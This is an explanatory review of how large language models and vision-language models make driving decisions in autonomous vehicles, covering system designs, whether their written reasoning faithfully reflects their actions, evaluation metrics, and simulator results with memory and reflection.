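# Large language models as high-level reasoners for autonomous driving: how they decide, what they know of the road, and whether their explanations are true

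## How a language model comes to make driving decisions

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Since 2023, researchers and companies have used such models to help drive cars. The model receives a text description or camera images of the road. It returns either a short high-level decision ("slow down", "change lane left") or a trajectory, a list of positions the car should reach at fixed time steps over the next few seconds. Conventional software, called the controller, turns that output into steering, throttle and brake commands. A language model driver is any system in which a language model makes the decision or plans the trajectory.

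Many of these systems also write about the scene and the choice before the car acts. This reasoning text may be one sentence or several paragraphs. Developers present it as both improving the driving and explaining it, which are separate claims.

### The conventional chain, and why people added language

A conventional self-driving system works in four stages. Perception finds the lanes, lights, vehicles and people in the sensor data, prediction forecasts where those road users will go, planning picks a trajectory, and control carries it out. *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives Apollo, an industrial driving platform, as an example of this design. Many of these planners use hand-written rules, such as a formula that sets the car's speed from the braking and stopping distances to the vehicle in front.

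Engineers like the chain of modules because they can debug each one separately. But Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *EMMA*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, that experts design the interfaces between modules for particular scenarios, and those interfaces may not suit a new environment. Later stages also amplify mistakes in perception, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025).

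End-to-end driving has no interfaces between modules, because a single network learns from recorded human driving to map sensor data straight to a trajectory. Such networks struggle with the "long tail" of situations too rare to appear often in the recordings. *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier system, ChauffeurNet, which could not learn an optimal driving policy even from 30 million training samples. It is also hard to find out why an end-to-end network did what it did.

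Language models looked like a remedy for all of this. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck ahead that is about to lose its cargo. A human driver who has never seen this happen still knows to keep back, whereas a network trained only on driving data needs many similar cases. A language model without any driving experience has still been trained on text about loose cargo, or at least about loads, ropes and gravity, and on text about traffic law. Sha and colleagues start from a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without signals. A human driver yields there even if there is time to accelerate through, but learning-based systems typically need elaborate rules or reward functions to do the same.

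Researchers also wanted driving systems that could explain their decisions. Sha and colleagues argue that society and regulators will not accept a driving system they cannot interpret. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) adds that software could monitor the written reasoning while the car runs, and that developers could reward good reasoning during training.

Words describe geometry poorly, so there was reason for doubt from the start. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that "trash bin" and "stalled car" differ greatly in meaning, although to a planner both are objects to avoid.

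### Three arrangements

Developers have connected language models to cars in three main ways. The method determines what information can reach the car's controls without first being put into words.

**A text model makes the decision.** In the simplest arrangement the model sees no images. Another program writes it a scene description, a structured text that lists the road layout, the car's own state and the vehicles nearby. LanguageMPC, which Sha and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-3.5, works like this. The model first picks the path to follow and the vehicles that deserve attention. It then picks a range of acceleration and steering, and finally a set of weights that balance the car's goals against each other. Those choices go as numbers to a model predictive controller, a program that at every time step computes the cheapest short sequence of control actions, carries out the first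 one and starts again. "Cheapest" refers to a cost with three parts:

$$C = C_{\text{track}} + C_{\text{action}} + C_{\text{safety}}$$

The first part grows as the car leaves its reference path, and the second grows as the car departs from the action the language model suggested or moves jerkily. The third grows as the distances to other vehicles move away from the desired distances. If the language model decides that the car must stop and wait, it selects a heavier weight for the second part, so that stopping gives a lower total than staying on schedule along the path. The language model makes a decision every few seconds, and the controller operates the car between decisions.

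The controller has its own measurements of position, speed and distance, which act on the pedals directly without passing through the text. Its safety term is only partly an independent guard against a bad decision, because the language model chooses which vehicles are relevant. The data for all the others are set to zero, and the safety term uses the data that remain. If the model wrongly dismisses a vehicle, the safety calculation leaves it out too.

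In DiLu, a related system with a memory of past drives, the scene description is the model's only source of information about current traffic, and a decoder turns the model's answer into an action. Even in this system, the decision may not depend on the model's written reasoning. A language model computes each token from everything before it, so the token that states the decision can draw directly on the scene description, regardless of the reasoning in between.

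**A vision-language model advises a faster planner.** A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input. VLMs are slow, and they locate objects in space imprecisely, so several groups have paired them with a conventional planner. Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DriveVLM*, a project of Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, have the VLM describe the weather, time of day, road and lanes, and then mark the objects that matter and assess how each could affect the car. It next chooses a sequence of high-level decisions from 17 categories, specifies what each one refers to and how long it lasts, and writes out a trajectory. In the paired version, DriveVLM-Dual, that slow trajectory goes to the planner:

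$$W_{\text{fast}} = \text{Planner}([W_{\text{slow}}, f])$$

Here $f$ stands for the planner's own input features, which bypass the VLM. If the planner is a neural network, it combines $W_{\text{slow}}$ with $f$ to produce a new trajectory. If it is an optimiser, it uses $W_{\text{slow}}$ only as the starting point for its search. The VLM may influence the final path a lot or very little, and readers can't tell which from its text.

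Chen and colleagues' AsyncDriver gives a language model an encoded map and routing instructions instead of camera images. The planner receives the model's internal state at the last token, as a vector, rather than text, so anything the model might write about the scene would be a by-product. The vector passes through a gate that starts at zero and can open during training. The planner also keeps its full view of the scene. Because old vectors stay useful for a while, the language model can run on only every third frame, which cuts computing time by nearly 40 per cent and lowers performance by about one per cent.

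**A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) is a single model that takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory.** Waymo's EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, receives surround-view video, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as plain text. It first writes a scene description, the coordinates of critical objects, what those objects are doing, and one of 12 high-level decisions. It then writes the trajectory, also as text.

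It is tempting to read this order as a causal chain in which the model looks, thinks and then acts. The mathematics does not require that. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the probability that a model with observation $o$ produces reasoning text $z$ and action $a$ as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The $o$ in the last factor lets the action bypass the text. The action depends on both the text and the original observation, and training alone determines how much weight each gets. The observation usually includes the ego state (the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path), which by itself largely predicts where the car will be in two seconds. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the separate network that produces the trajectory has access to the stored internal state for the images, past motion and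 prompt as well as for the reasoning (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*).

Driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) differ in whether and how their written reasoning can affect the driving action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) sort several of them on this basis in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. In AutoVLA, the action tokens follow the reasoning in the same sequence. ORION conditions its planner on a single learned vector rather than on the text it has written. OmniDrive's planner does not take the reasoning as input, so the text cannot affect the path.

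EMMA gives an early hint that a model's trajectory can depend only loosely on the rationale it writes. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between a model that wrote its rationale before the trajectory and one that wrote it afterwards. They suggest that, when time is short, the model could write the trajectory first and stop there. A rationale written after the trajectory cannot have influenced it. The finding therefore suggests that EMMA benefits from rationales mainly during training, and much less from having one to read while driving, though it does not prove that a rationale written first has no effect.

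### Three claims, and an older question

Advocates of language model drivers claim that these systems drive better in unusual situations, that they bring common sense and knowledge of traffic rules, and that their reasoning text shows why the car acted as it did.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model might know the highway code and still steer badly, or drive well for reasons that its text never mentions. Tang and colleagues stress a similar distinction among text that matches the scene, text that the action relies on, and safe driving. They note that a planner may not use a correct description, and may also rely on a wrong one and do something dangerous.

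The question of whether a driving system's explanations are true predates the use of language models for driving. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. They then froze it and trained a second network to describe and explain its behaviour, in pairs such as "the car slows down" and "because the light is red". They distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the system that acted, from rationalisations, which justify the behaviour after the fact.

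To get introspective explanations, they aligned the attention maps of the two networks, which mark the parts of the image that most affect each network's output. The explaining network then had to use roughly the same regions as the driving network. For comparison, a version without this alignment produced rationalisations. In one clip, the driving network's attention was on the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions' explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned version's was that the car was turning right.

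To get training text, the group built the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X), which has 6,984 videos, more than 77 hours of driving and over 26,000 annotated actions. Crowd workers watched each video, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. The workers had not driven the cars and could not ask the drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" therefore consists of rationalisations, and that nobody can collect a true human-written record of what a network computed.

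In their study, human judges rated explanations for 250 video clips, accepting 66.0 per cent from a loosely tied version, 64.0 per cent from the rationalising version and 62.4 per cent from a tightly tied one. The gap between the first two is five clips. Judges can tell whether an explanation fits the video but not whether it describes what the network did, so their ratings could hardly have separated the two sorts of explanation even if the difference inside the network were large.

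In the 2018 design, the explaining network took the driving network's output as an input, so the text came second. Driving VLAs usually produce the text first, which means the text can shape the action, but doesn't guarantee that it does.

### Plausible, faithful and functional

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, takes its main distinction from the language researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. They separate plausible explanations from faithful ones and hold that only an intervention can establish that an explanation is faithful. An intervention means deliberately changing something and observing the effect on the output.

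A *plausible* explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Manalu and colleagues use the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". If the camera shows a pedestrian, a passenger will accept this explanation even if the network braked only because the car had already been losing speed.

A *faithful* explanation gives the factors that actually produced the decision. Foutter and colleagues imagine a fallen tree across the lane. The explanation mentions the tree and the clear lane beside it, and the car changes lanes. If the explanation is faithful, the car should carry straight on in the same scene without the tree.

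*Functional* reasoning is text whose presence improves driving, whether or not it is faithful. If a car gets through roadworks more smoothly when the model first writes about the cones than when its developers switch the writing off, the text is functional. It may still be a false account of the model's decision, for example if the gain came from the extra computation that writing involves and had nothing to do with the cones.

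Reasoning-action agreement, which is easy to mistake for faithfulness, is the degree to which the manoeuvre in the text matches the trajectory. For example, the two agree when the text describes a stop and the planned path includes one. Foutter and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the text and the path can both be derived from the same image without either depending on the other.

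### How researchers score the driving

Most studies use one of two kinds of test. An *open-loop test* runs on recorded drives. At each moment the model plans a trajectory, the researchers compare it with what the human driver did next, and the recording rolls on regardless. The usual score is displacement error, the distance in metres between the two trajectories. Averaged over $T$ time steps it is the average displacement error (ADE, or "L2" in some papers):

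$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t - a_t^{*} \rVert$$

where $a_t$ is the planned position at step $t$ and $a_t^{*}$ the human driver's. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. If a plan is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6 metres after one, two and three seconds, its ADE is 0.8 metres and its FDE 1.6.

Displacement error is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into it. Tang and colleagues note that it may penalise safe behaviour that differs from the human driver's. If the human waited behind a delivery van and the model plans a good pass around it, the model scores badly. Mistakes also never build up, because the next frame puts the car back on the human's path. Some researchers apply the same formula to two trajectories from one model, before and after they edit its text or images. The result then measures how far the edit moved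 the plan, not whether the plan was good.

In a *closed-loop test* the model's plan moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, so what the model sees next depends on what it has just done. If it brakes late, for example, it has less room for the next decision. Researchers count collisions, measure how much of the route the car completes, and often combine these into a single driving score. Such scores are much better evidence for the first claim than displacement error, although they apply only to the simulator and scenarios used. They also don't test the third claim. Nguyen and colleagues point to two driving VLAs that have strong trajectory scores, but one contradicts itself in its reasoning text and the other wavers from step to step between turning left and turning right.

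## Simulator experiments: from a described scene to a moving car

A traffic simulator holds the exact position, speed and lane of every vehicle, so a language model can drive in one without a camera. *LimSim++* (Fu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) provides a platform for such experiments, built on two existing simulators, SUMO for the traffic and CARLA for the camera images. At each decision, the software collects information about the roads and vehicles around the car, adds the route and the task, and writes it all out in plain language, much as DiLu's scene descriptor does.

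### One decision on a motorway

Take a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane of two. A slower car is 30 metres ahead at 20 m/s, and the left lane is free. A scene description might read:

> Your car is in the right lane of two. Speed: 25.0 m/s. Ahead in your lane: car A, distance 30.0 m, speed 20.0 m/s. Left lane: no vehicle within 100 m in either direction. Available actions: LANE_LEFT, IDLE, FASTER, SLOWER.

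The program can also supply the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{30}{25 - 20} = 6 \text{ seconds}$$

That is how long the car has before it hits car A if neither changes speed. Six seconds is a comfortable margin. Fu and colleagues' scoring system, for example, deducts safety points only when the time falls below five seconds.

A typical answer would be: "Car A is slower than my car, and I would reach it in six seconds. The left lane is clear, so I can pass without braking. Decision: LANE_LEFT."

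In highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, the command LANE_LEFT moves the car's target from the centre of its lane to the centre of the next. The command doesn't include a steering angle, so a controller steers in proportion to the remaining sideways distance and eases off as the car nears the new centre, to avoid overshooting. A second controller holds the speed at 25 m/s. If the lane change takes three seconds, car A is still 15 metres ahead at the end, and the two cars draw level three seconds later.

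SLOWER would have lowered the target speed instead. Braking at a gentle 1 m/s², the car needs five seconds to match car A's speed and ends up 17.5 metres behind it. IDLE keeps the car's speed the same, so a second later, when the model next chooses an action, the gap is 25 metres and the time to collision is five seconds. One IDLE is harmless here, but five in a row would leave a gap of five metres.

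Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, gave a similar case to two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They described the scene with only four numbers: the car's speed, 25 m/s, and the time to collision in each of three lanes, which was six seconds in its own lane, two in the left and three in the right. The prompt set a target speed of about 30 m/s and allowed the model to speed up if the time in its own lane was clearly above three seconds. Both models chose IDLE, though the researchers thought a human would choose FASTER.

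Anvar and colleagues read this as too much caution, but in cases like this one the description doesn't give the model enough information to judge whether speeding up is safe. Six seconds to collision could mean a gap of 30 metres closing at 5 m/s, or 6 metres closing at 1 m/s. Speeding up by 5 m/s would cut the time to collision to three seconds in the first case and one second in the second. In a clearer case from the same study, the car had one second to collision in its own lane, one on the left and four on the right. The prompt's instruction for this situation was to change to the safer lane, but both models chose SLOWER.

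### Sentences, vectors and grids

Every form of input loses information, and a templated sentence loses whatever its template has no slot for. Wen and colleagues use the example of a truck with loose cargo to argue for common sense. The description above would present that truck as an ordinary slow vehicle, so the model would not apply whatever it had learned about ropes and gravity. Someone would first have to anticipate this rare case and add a slot for unsecured loads.

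The second form gives the model numbers directly instead of sentences. *Driving with LLMs* (Chen, Sinavski and colleagues, 2023), from the British self-driving company Wayve, describes each scene in several tables. One has about 30 rows for vehicles, with their speed, relative position, orientation, size and class. Another has about 20 rows for pedestrians and includes whether each intends to cross, information that a simulator can provide but a camera cannot. Further tables hold the route and the car's own state. A small network converts the tables into the same kind of internal vectors that the language model, LLaMA-7B, uses for words.

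Chen and colleagues taught the language model to read this new input in two stages. They first froze the language model and trained the small network until the combined system could reproduce templated captions of the scene. They then trained the small network together with a small set of weights added to the language model, using questions and answers about 10,000 scenes. The driving actions came from another network, which had learned to drive in the simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and answers from a caption that listed the scene, the expert network's actions and how much attention it had paid to each road user. The model therefore learned to give GPT-3.5's guesses about why another network acted as it did. The attention figures give these explanations some basis in that network's processing, but they are still mostly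 rationalisations.

In an open-loop test on 1,000 new scenes, the language model predicted the expert's pedal use and steering more accurately than a comparison network without a pretrained language model. On normalised scales, its average error for acceleration and braking was 0.066, against the network's 0.180, and its average error for steering was 0.014, against 0.111. But it identified the state of traffic lights correctly only 72 per cent of the time, against the network's 90 per cent, and misjudged their distance by 6.6 metres on average, against 0.4. A model like this can brake correctly for a red light while its explanation gives the wrong distance to it.

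Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the language model was also trained on 16 question-and-answer pairs per scene and the other network was not. They also had not got the system to drive in a closed loop, which they attribute partly to numerical errors. GPT-3.5 graded the model's answers to open questions and gave an average of 8.4 out of 10, while human graders gave 7.7. GPT-3.5 also gave 2.9 to a system that always answered "I don't know", which the humans scored at zero.

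Vectors keep exact numbers, at least until the language model reads them, but they have the same fixed slots as the sentences and a person can't read them. Bird's-eye-view tokens, the third form, encode a grid seen from above. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) packs cells about two metres wide into 324 tokens, which preserves the layout of the road but blurs exact positions and gives a person no text to check.

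### LanguageMPC: adjusting the controller

A command like SLOWER leaves open how hard to brake. One solution is to have the model write the numbers itself.

*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) describes a merging experiment in which the model writes a list of accelerations. The simulator applies the first five values, which cover one second and lie between −2.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the model then writes a new list.

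In LanguageMPC, Sha and colleagues instead let the language model change the cost function that the controller minimises. A program first draws three possible paths for every vehicle, along the centres of the three nearest lanes. GPT-3.5 picks the most likely path for each other vehicle and the path its own car should follow, then disregards the vehicles it considers irrelevant. Because language models handle exact numbers poorly, it suggests ranges for acceleration and steering, and the program takes the midpoint of each. The weights in the cost function come from a prepared pool.

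The tracking part of the cost is

$$C_{\text{track}} = X^{\top} W_x X + V^{\top} W_v V + \Theta^{\top} W_\theta \Theta$$

$X$, $V$ and $\Theta$ represent position, velocity and angle (steering and heading), measured relative to the path the car should follow. Each $W$ is a diagonal matrix of weights, so each product is a weighted sum of squares. The penalty for being two metres off the path is four times the penalty for being one metre off.

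The action part is

$$C_{\text{action}} = (A-\hat{A})^{\top} W_s (A-\hat{A}) + \nabla A^{\top} W_g \nabla A + \nabla^2 A^{\top} W_l \nabla^2 A$$

$A$ is the acceleration and steering that the controller is evaluating, and $\hat{A}$, the action bias, is the midpoint of the range GPT-3.5 chose. The first term penalises departures from $\hat{A}$. The other two penalise abrupt changes in acceleration and steering, which passengers feel as jerks.

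The safety part is

$$C_{\text{safety}} = w_{\text{saf}} \sum_i (d_i - \hat{d}_i)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to vehicle $i$ and $\hat{d}_i$ the desired distance. As written, the formula penalises a car for being ten metres too far away as much as for being ten metres too close.

Back on the motorway, suppose that traffic now fills the left lane and the model chooses gentle braking, between −3 and −1 m/s², so the action bias is −2. The tracking part favours holding 25 m/s, which means an acceleration of zero. With only those two pulls, and weights $w_t$ and $w_s$, the controller minimises

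$$w_t a^2 + w_s (a+2)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = -\frac{2w_s}{w_t + w_s}$$

Equal weights give an acceleration of −1 m/s². If the model makes $w_s$ four times as large as $w_t$, the acceleration is −1.6 m/s². If the car holds that acceleration until the speeds match, the remaining gap is 17.5 metres in the first case and about 22 metres in the second.

Sha and colleagues tested the system in SUMO on 25 scenes for each of five situations, leaving out easy ones. They compared it with the same controller using fixed weights, which they had tuned and tried on real vehicles, and with four drivers trained by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives collisions, then overall cost, where lower is better:

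| Situation | LanguageMPC | Fixed weights | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with signals | 0 / 96.1 | 2 / 160.2 | 6–7 / 168.6–179.6 |
| Junction without signals | 0 / 145.7 | 2 / 235.6 | 7–9 / 251.2–262.7 |
| Lane driving | 0 / 13.0 | 0 / 18.9 | 0 / 16.5–17.7 |
| Roundabout | 0 / 110.3 | 1 / 112.7 | 4–6 / 113.6–125.8 |
| Emergency obstacle | 3 / 128.7 | 8 / 150.7 | 7–11 / 140.3–157.2 |

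The overall cost combines delays to other traffic, travel time and two penalties for crowding other vehicles or making them brake. It leaves out collisions, so the table also lists those. Sha and colleagues write that their system had no collisions, but their results include three with emergency obstacles.

The reinforcement learning drivers crashed in 25 to 31 of the 125 scenes, so beating them is weak evidence that LanguageMPC drives well. The fixed-weight controller is a better comparison. It had 13 collisions and failed to finish 15 times, while LanguageMPC had three of each. That is a real improvement, but some of it may come from taking longer, since LanguageMPC averaged 42 seconds at junctions without signals and the fixed-weight controller averaged 31. Sha and colleagues did not test a controller with a simple hand-written rule to be more cautious at junctions, which would have shown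 how much GPT-3.5's knowledge of traffic adds.

The experiments also included runs with parts of the system switched off. At the same junctions, letting GPT-3.5 only predict paths and select vehicles lowered the cost from 235.6 to 218.5, while letting it set only the action bias and weights lowered it to 167.8. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the controller what to do and how firmly, and less from judging which vehicles mattered.

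One of their examples does look like knowledge of traffic rules. As the car went straight through a junction, the model disregarded a left-turning vehicle because that vehicle had to give way. It also stayed behind a slow car because overtaking in the junction was illegal, whereas a reinforcement learning driver overtook there. But the controller no longer had any data on the left-turning vehicle, so the manoeuvre was safe only if that vehicle did give way.

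*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) develops the same idea. The model first restates the aim of the drive, then sets every weight to a whole number from 0 to 10, and then explains the changes to the passenger in simple terms. Its prompt forbids any mention of weights or costs in that explanation. Unlike the explanation, which the model writes after setting the weights, the restated aim could affect them.

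### Newer models, and the appeal of driving slowly

Caution also explains much of Anvar and colleagues' results, in which two small models drove 100 simulated episodes in each of three settings. In one motorway setting, Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94 per cent of episodes, against 79 per cent for a driver trained by reinforcement learning. Gemma never changed lanes and averaged about 20.5 m/s, although the prompt asked for about 30 when safe. Driving slowly is an easy way to score well in this simulator, because a slow car meets fewer others. Merging was harder, and Qwen3-14B avoided collisions in only 31 per cent of those episodes.

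The problem persists in larger and newer models. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in SUMO, where they drove by setting target speeds, braking, changing lanes and choosing turns. Each model had to arrive without a collision and before a deadline, usually ten seconds more than SUMO's built-in driver needed. On the 80 tasks with a single language model driver, Qwen3.8-Max did best, arriving in 65 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Sol arrived in 20 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions, but it averaged only 11.4 km/h, against 19.2 for Qwen3.8-Max. The small Qwen3-VL-8B arrived about as rarely as GPT-5.6-Sol, but because it crashed, with 27 collisions across the full set of 112 tasks.

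These models also had to serve a simulated passenger, who asked for things like music or a slower ride. When Yang and colleagues removed the passenger, GLM-5.3-Flash's arrival rate on the same 80 tasks rose from 45 to 62.5 per cent. The arrival rates with a passenger therefore understate how well the models drive when driving is their only job, though GLM-5.3-Flash still failed more than a third of its trips without one.

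Even a strong model needs more than an exact description of the present moment. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra in dense five-lane traffic in highway-env. Given only the current positions, speeds and accelerations, the model got through 30 decisions without a collision in 50 per cent of runs. When it was also given the two previous moments, which showed how the traffic was changing, it succeeded in 66.7 per cent.

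*Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides better evidence for the first claim, about unusual situations. Gemma-27B, with no training for the task, avoided collisions in 68 per cent of scenes with pedestrians. Two reinforcement learning drivers trained without pedestrians did so in 42.8 and 17.7 per cent. The language model's training data included text about pedestrians, which is the advantage its advocates have in mind. It still failed in about a third of the scenes, and the test does not show how it would compare with a driver trained on pedestrians.

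Some of the best results depend heavily on the software around the language model. In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 proposes manoeuvres. Before the car acts, a world model, which is a program that predicts how the scene will develop, simulates the next second of each manoeuvre. This check raised the share of the route completed from 61 to 80 per cent and cut the collision rate from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent.

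### When the scene data are wrong

Nearly all of these drivers received exact data from the simulator. Real sensors make errors, and time to collision is sensitive to them. In the motorway example, if a sensor measured car A's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, a 10% error, the calculated time to collision would be ten seconds instead of six, and a situation that needs attention soon could seem to need none. If the sensor measured 18 m/s, the calculated time would be 4.3 seconds.

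This makes failures in a simulator more informative than successes. If a model drives badly with perfect data, either its decisions are at fault or the description left out something it needed. Driving well shows only that the model can make good decisions when another system has already solved perception.

In *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested driving with part of the scene missing, using camera images rather than text. As the car drove in CARLA, they covered traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians and bicycles in the images. Each time, a VLM took over from the conventional driving system. It used earlier frames to guess what the covered area might hide, then planned a few cautious moves or stopped to watch. Separate rules triggered a new plan if the covered areas moved or their number changed.

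Hu and colleagues report that this improved the driving scores of both conventional systems they tried. This is evidence that general knowledge can help fill a gap in the data, provided the system can detect the gap. In their experiment, the cover triggered the handover and marked where to look. When a detector misses a motorcycle, nothing signals that data is missing, and on the motorway the scene description would still list the left lane as free.

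## Simulator experiments with memory and reflection

Most of the language models in those experiments made each decision with no record of earlier ones. If one pulled into an occupied lane and crashed, it could make the same choice the next time it met the same gap. Wen and colleagues gave DiLu a memory and a reflection step to prevent this. The memory stores past driving situations and the reasoning that went with them, and the software searches it for cases like the present one. In the reflection step, a language model reviews the decisions after the drive, corrects the bad ones and saves the lesson. The model's weights never change, so everything it learns reaches it as text in the prompt.

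### How DiLu drives

DiLu runs in highway-env. Wen and colleagues first write five memories by hand, each with a scene description, a worked piece of reasoning and the right decision. They compare this to driving school. The system then repeats the same steps once a second:

1. A program writes the scene description.
2. An embedding model turns the description into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.
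3. A database finds the stored descriptions with the closest vectors, usually one, three or five of them, and returns them with their reasoning.
4. The program builds a prompt from fixed instructions, the retrieved cases, the current description, the available actions and an intention. The default intention is to drive safely and avoid collisions.
5. GPT-3.5 writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of one of five actions: accelerate, keep speed, slow down, change lane left or change lane right.
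6. A decoder passes that action to the simulator.

Few-shot prompting means showing a model a few worked examples instead of retraining it. The examples may disagree. In one prompt that Wen and colleagues print, the car keeps its speed in two of the three retrieved cases and slows down in the third, so the model still has to work out which case fits.

If the drive ended without a collision, the program saves several of the decisions to the memory unchanged. If the car crashed, GPT-4 receives the scene description and GPT-3.5's reasoning, then writes an analysis of the mistake, a corrected version of the reasoning and decision, and advice for the future. The program saves the corrected version to the memory.

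In one such crash, the car was at position 480.91 metres and travelling at 19.34 m/s. Another car in the lane to the right was at 481.25 metres and travelling at 17.82 m/s. GPT-3.5 called the distance appropriate, changed lane and hit it. GPT-4 pointed out that the other car was only slightly ahead, and calculated a time to collision:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{481.25 - 480.91}{19.34 - 17.82} = \frac{0.34}{1.52} \approx 0.22 \text{ seconds}$$

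It decided that the car should have slowed down instead. This is sensible, but the calculation doesn't suit the situation, because cars are several metres long and two cars whose positions differ by 34 centimetres are side by side. If the other car had been slightly faster, the same formula would have predicted no collision, even though the lane would still have been occupied. This reasoning is now a model answer for similar scenes.

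### DiLu's results

The main test was driving on a busy four-lane motorway. A run lasted 30 decisions, or 30 simulated seconds, and counted as a success if the car hit nothing. Wen and colleagues ran each setting ten times with different random traffic.

Without memory, GPT-3.5 never completed a run, and the median run lasted fewer than five decisions. With 40 memories, the median run lasted 25 decisions when the prompt included one example and 27 when it included three. With five examples, the system completed almost every run.

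Without memory, GPT-3.5 rarely kept the car out of a collision for even five seconds, although it presumably knew that two cars cannot occupy the same space. Common sense alone was not enough, and Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that a language model cannot do this task without some adaptation.

On the four-lane motorway, DiLu succeeded in 70 per cent of runs and GRAD, a driver trained by reinforcement learning, in 69 per cent. When moved without further training to a five-lane motorway with denser traffic, DiLu succeeded in 35 per cent of runs and GRAD in about 10 per cent.

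Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that a language model generalises better, but the two systems were given different goals. GRAD's reward was 0.2 for each step it survived plus up to 0.8 for speed. A crash ended the rewards, so this scheme discouraged crashes but also strongly encouraged fast driving. DiLu was prompted only to drive safely, and the test counted only collisions.

The amount of training is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues write that GRAD trained for 600,000 episodes, but their appendix gives 600,000 action steps, which would be only about 20,000 full-length runs, though still far more than 40 memories.

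The samples are also small. A driver that succeeds half the time would complete at least seven of ten runs about one time in six. The comparison with GRAD used ten test scenes per setting, and 35 per cent of ten is not a whole number, so some scenes must have been run more than once.

DiLu took 5 to 10 seconds per decision, including the time to reach OpenAI's servers. The simulator can wait that long, but a real car at 25 m/s would travel 125 to 250 metres before the decision arrived.

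### What the retrieved examples add

The evidence is fairly consistent that relevant examples help. When Wen and colleagues kept the memory at 20 cases but put five of them in each prompt instead of three, the median run grew from 13 decisions to the full 30. In the densest traffic, it grew from 5 to 23.

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTSCODRIVER*, found a similar pattern with the same simulator, GPT-3.5 and a memory of ten cases. For a single car on the motorway, the median run lasted 3.5 decisions with no examples, 4 with one, 5.5 with three and 16.5 with five. Each figure comes from ten runs.

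AgentsCoDriver also lets cars message each other. At one junction, one car sends a message that it is turning right at 2.03 m/s, and the other slows down to let it finish. In a test with two such cars, messaging raised the success rate from about 50 to 80 per cent. Hu and colleagues also report longer runs than DiLu's. However, the AgentsCoDriver figures in that comparison match results from its junction experiments, some with one car and some with two, so the comparison doesn't show which system drives better on a motorway.

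The largest gain from memory comes from LimSim++, where Fu and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 50 to 100 per cent with only ten memories. After the first runs, they used expert knowledge to correct the model's mistakes, stored the corrections as memories, and tested the model again on the same route. The result shows that GPT-3.5 can follow expert corrections on a route where it has already failed.

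In one of those failures, GPT-3.5 approached a junction without traffic lights, decided that it had to halt at the stop line, and waited a long way back until time ran out. With a relevant memory in the prompt, it concluded that it did not need to stop. So the traffic rule came from the memory, not from what GPT-3.5 already knew.

Without memory, GPT-4 succeeded in 90 per cent of runs on that route but took 16 seconds per decision. GPT-3.5 with memory took about three seconds. This suggests that memory could be used to let a small, fast model drive with the help of a slower and better one.

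Mei, Ma and colleagues built LeapAD around that idea in *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving*. LeapAD drives in the CARLA simulator from camera images. A VLM first describes the few objects that matter, such as a stop sign or a cyclist. In the slow process, GPT-4 makes decisions from these descriptions, and the system stores thousands of the decisions in a memory with their reasoning. The researchers then train a much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on the stored decisions. This model is the fast process, which takes over the driving and runs about five times as fast as the slow one. As it drives, it also retrieves similar cases from the memory and adds them to its prompt.

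Mei and colleagues measured those two uses separately. Their driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for accidents and other infractions. In a town that the memories did not cover, the small model scored 66.4 after training alone and 75.7 when it could also retrieve examples. With memories from the test town, the scores were 69.9 and 78.1. The model had already trained on the same memories, so the extra eight or nine points came from having relevant cases in the prompt.

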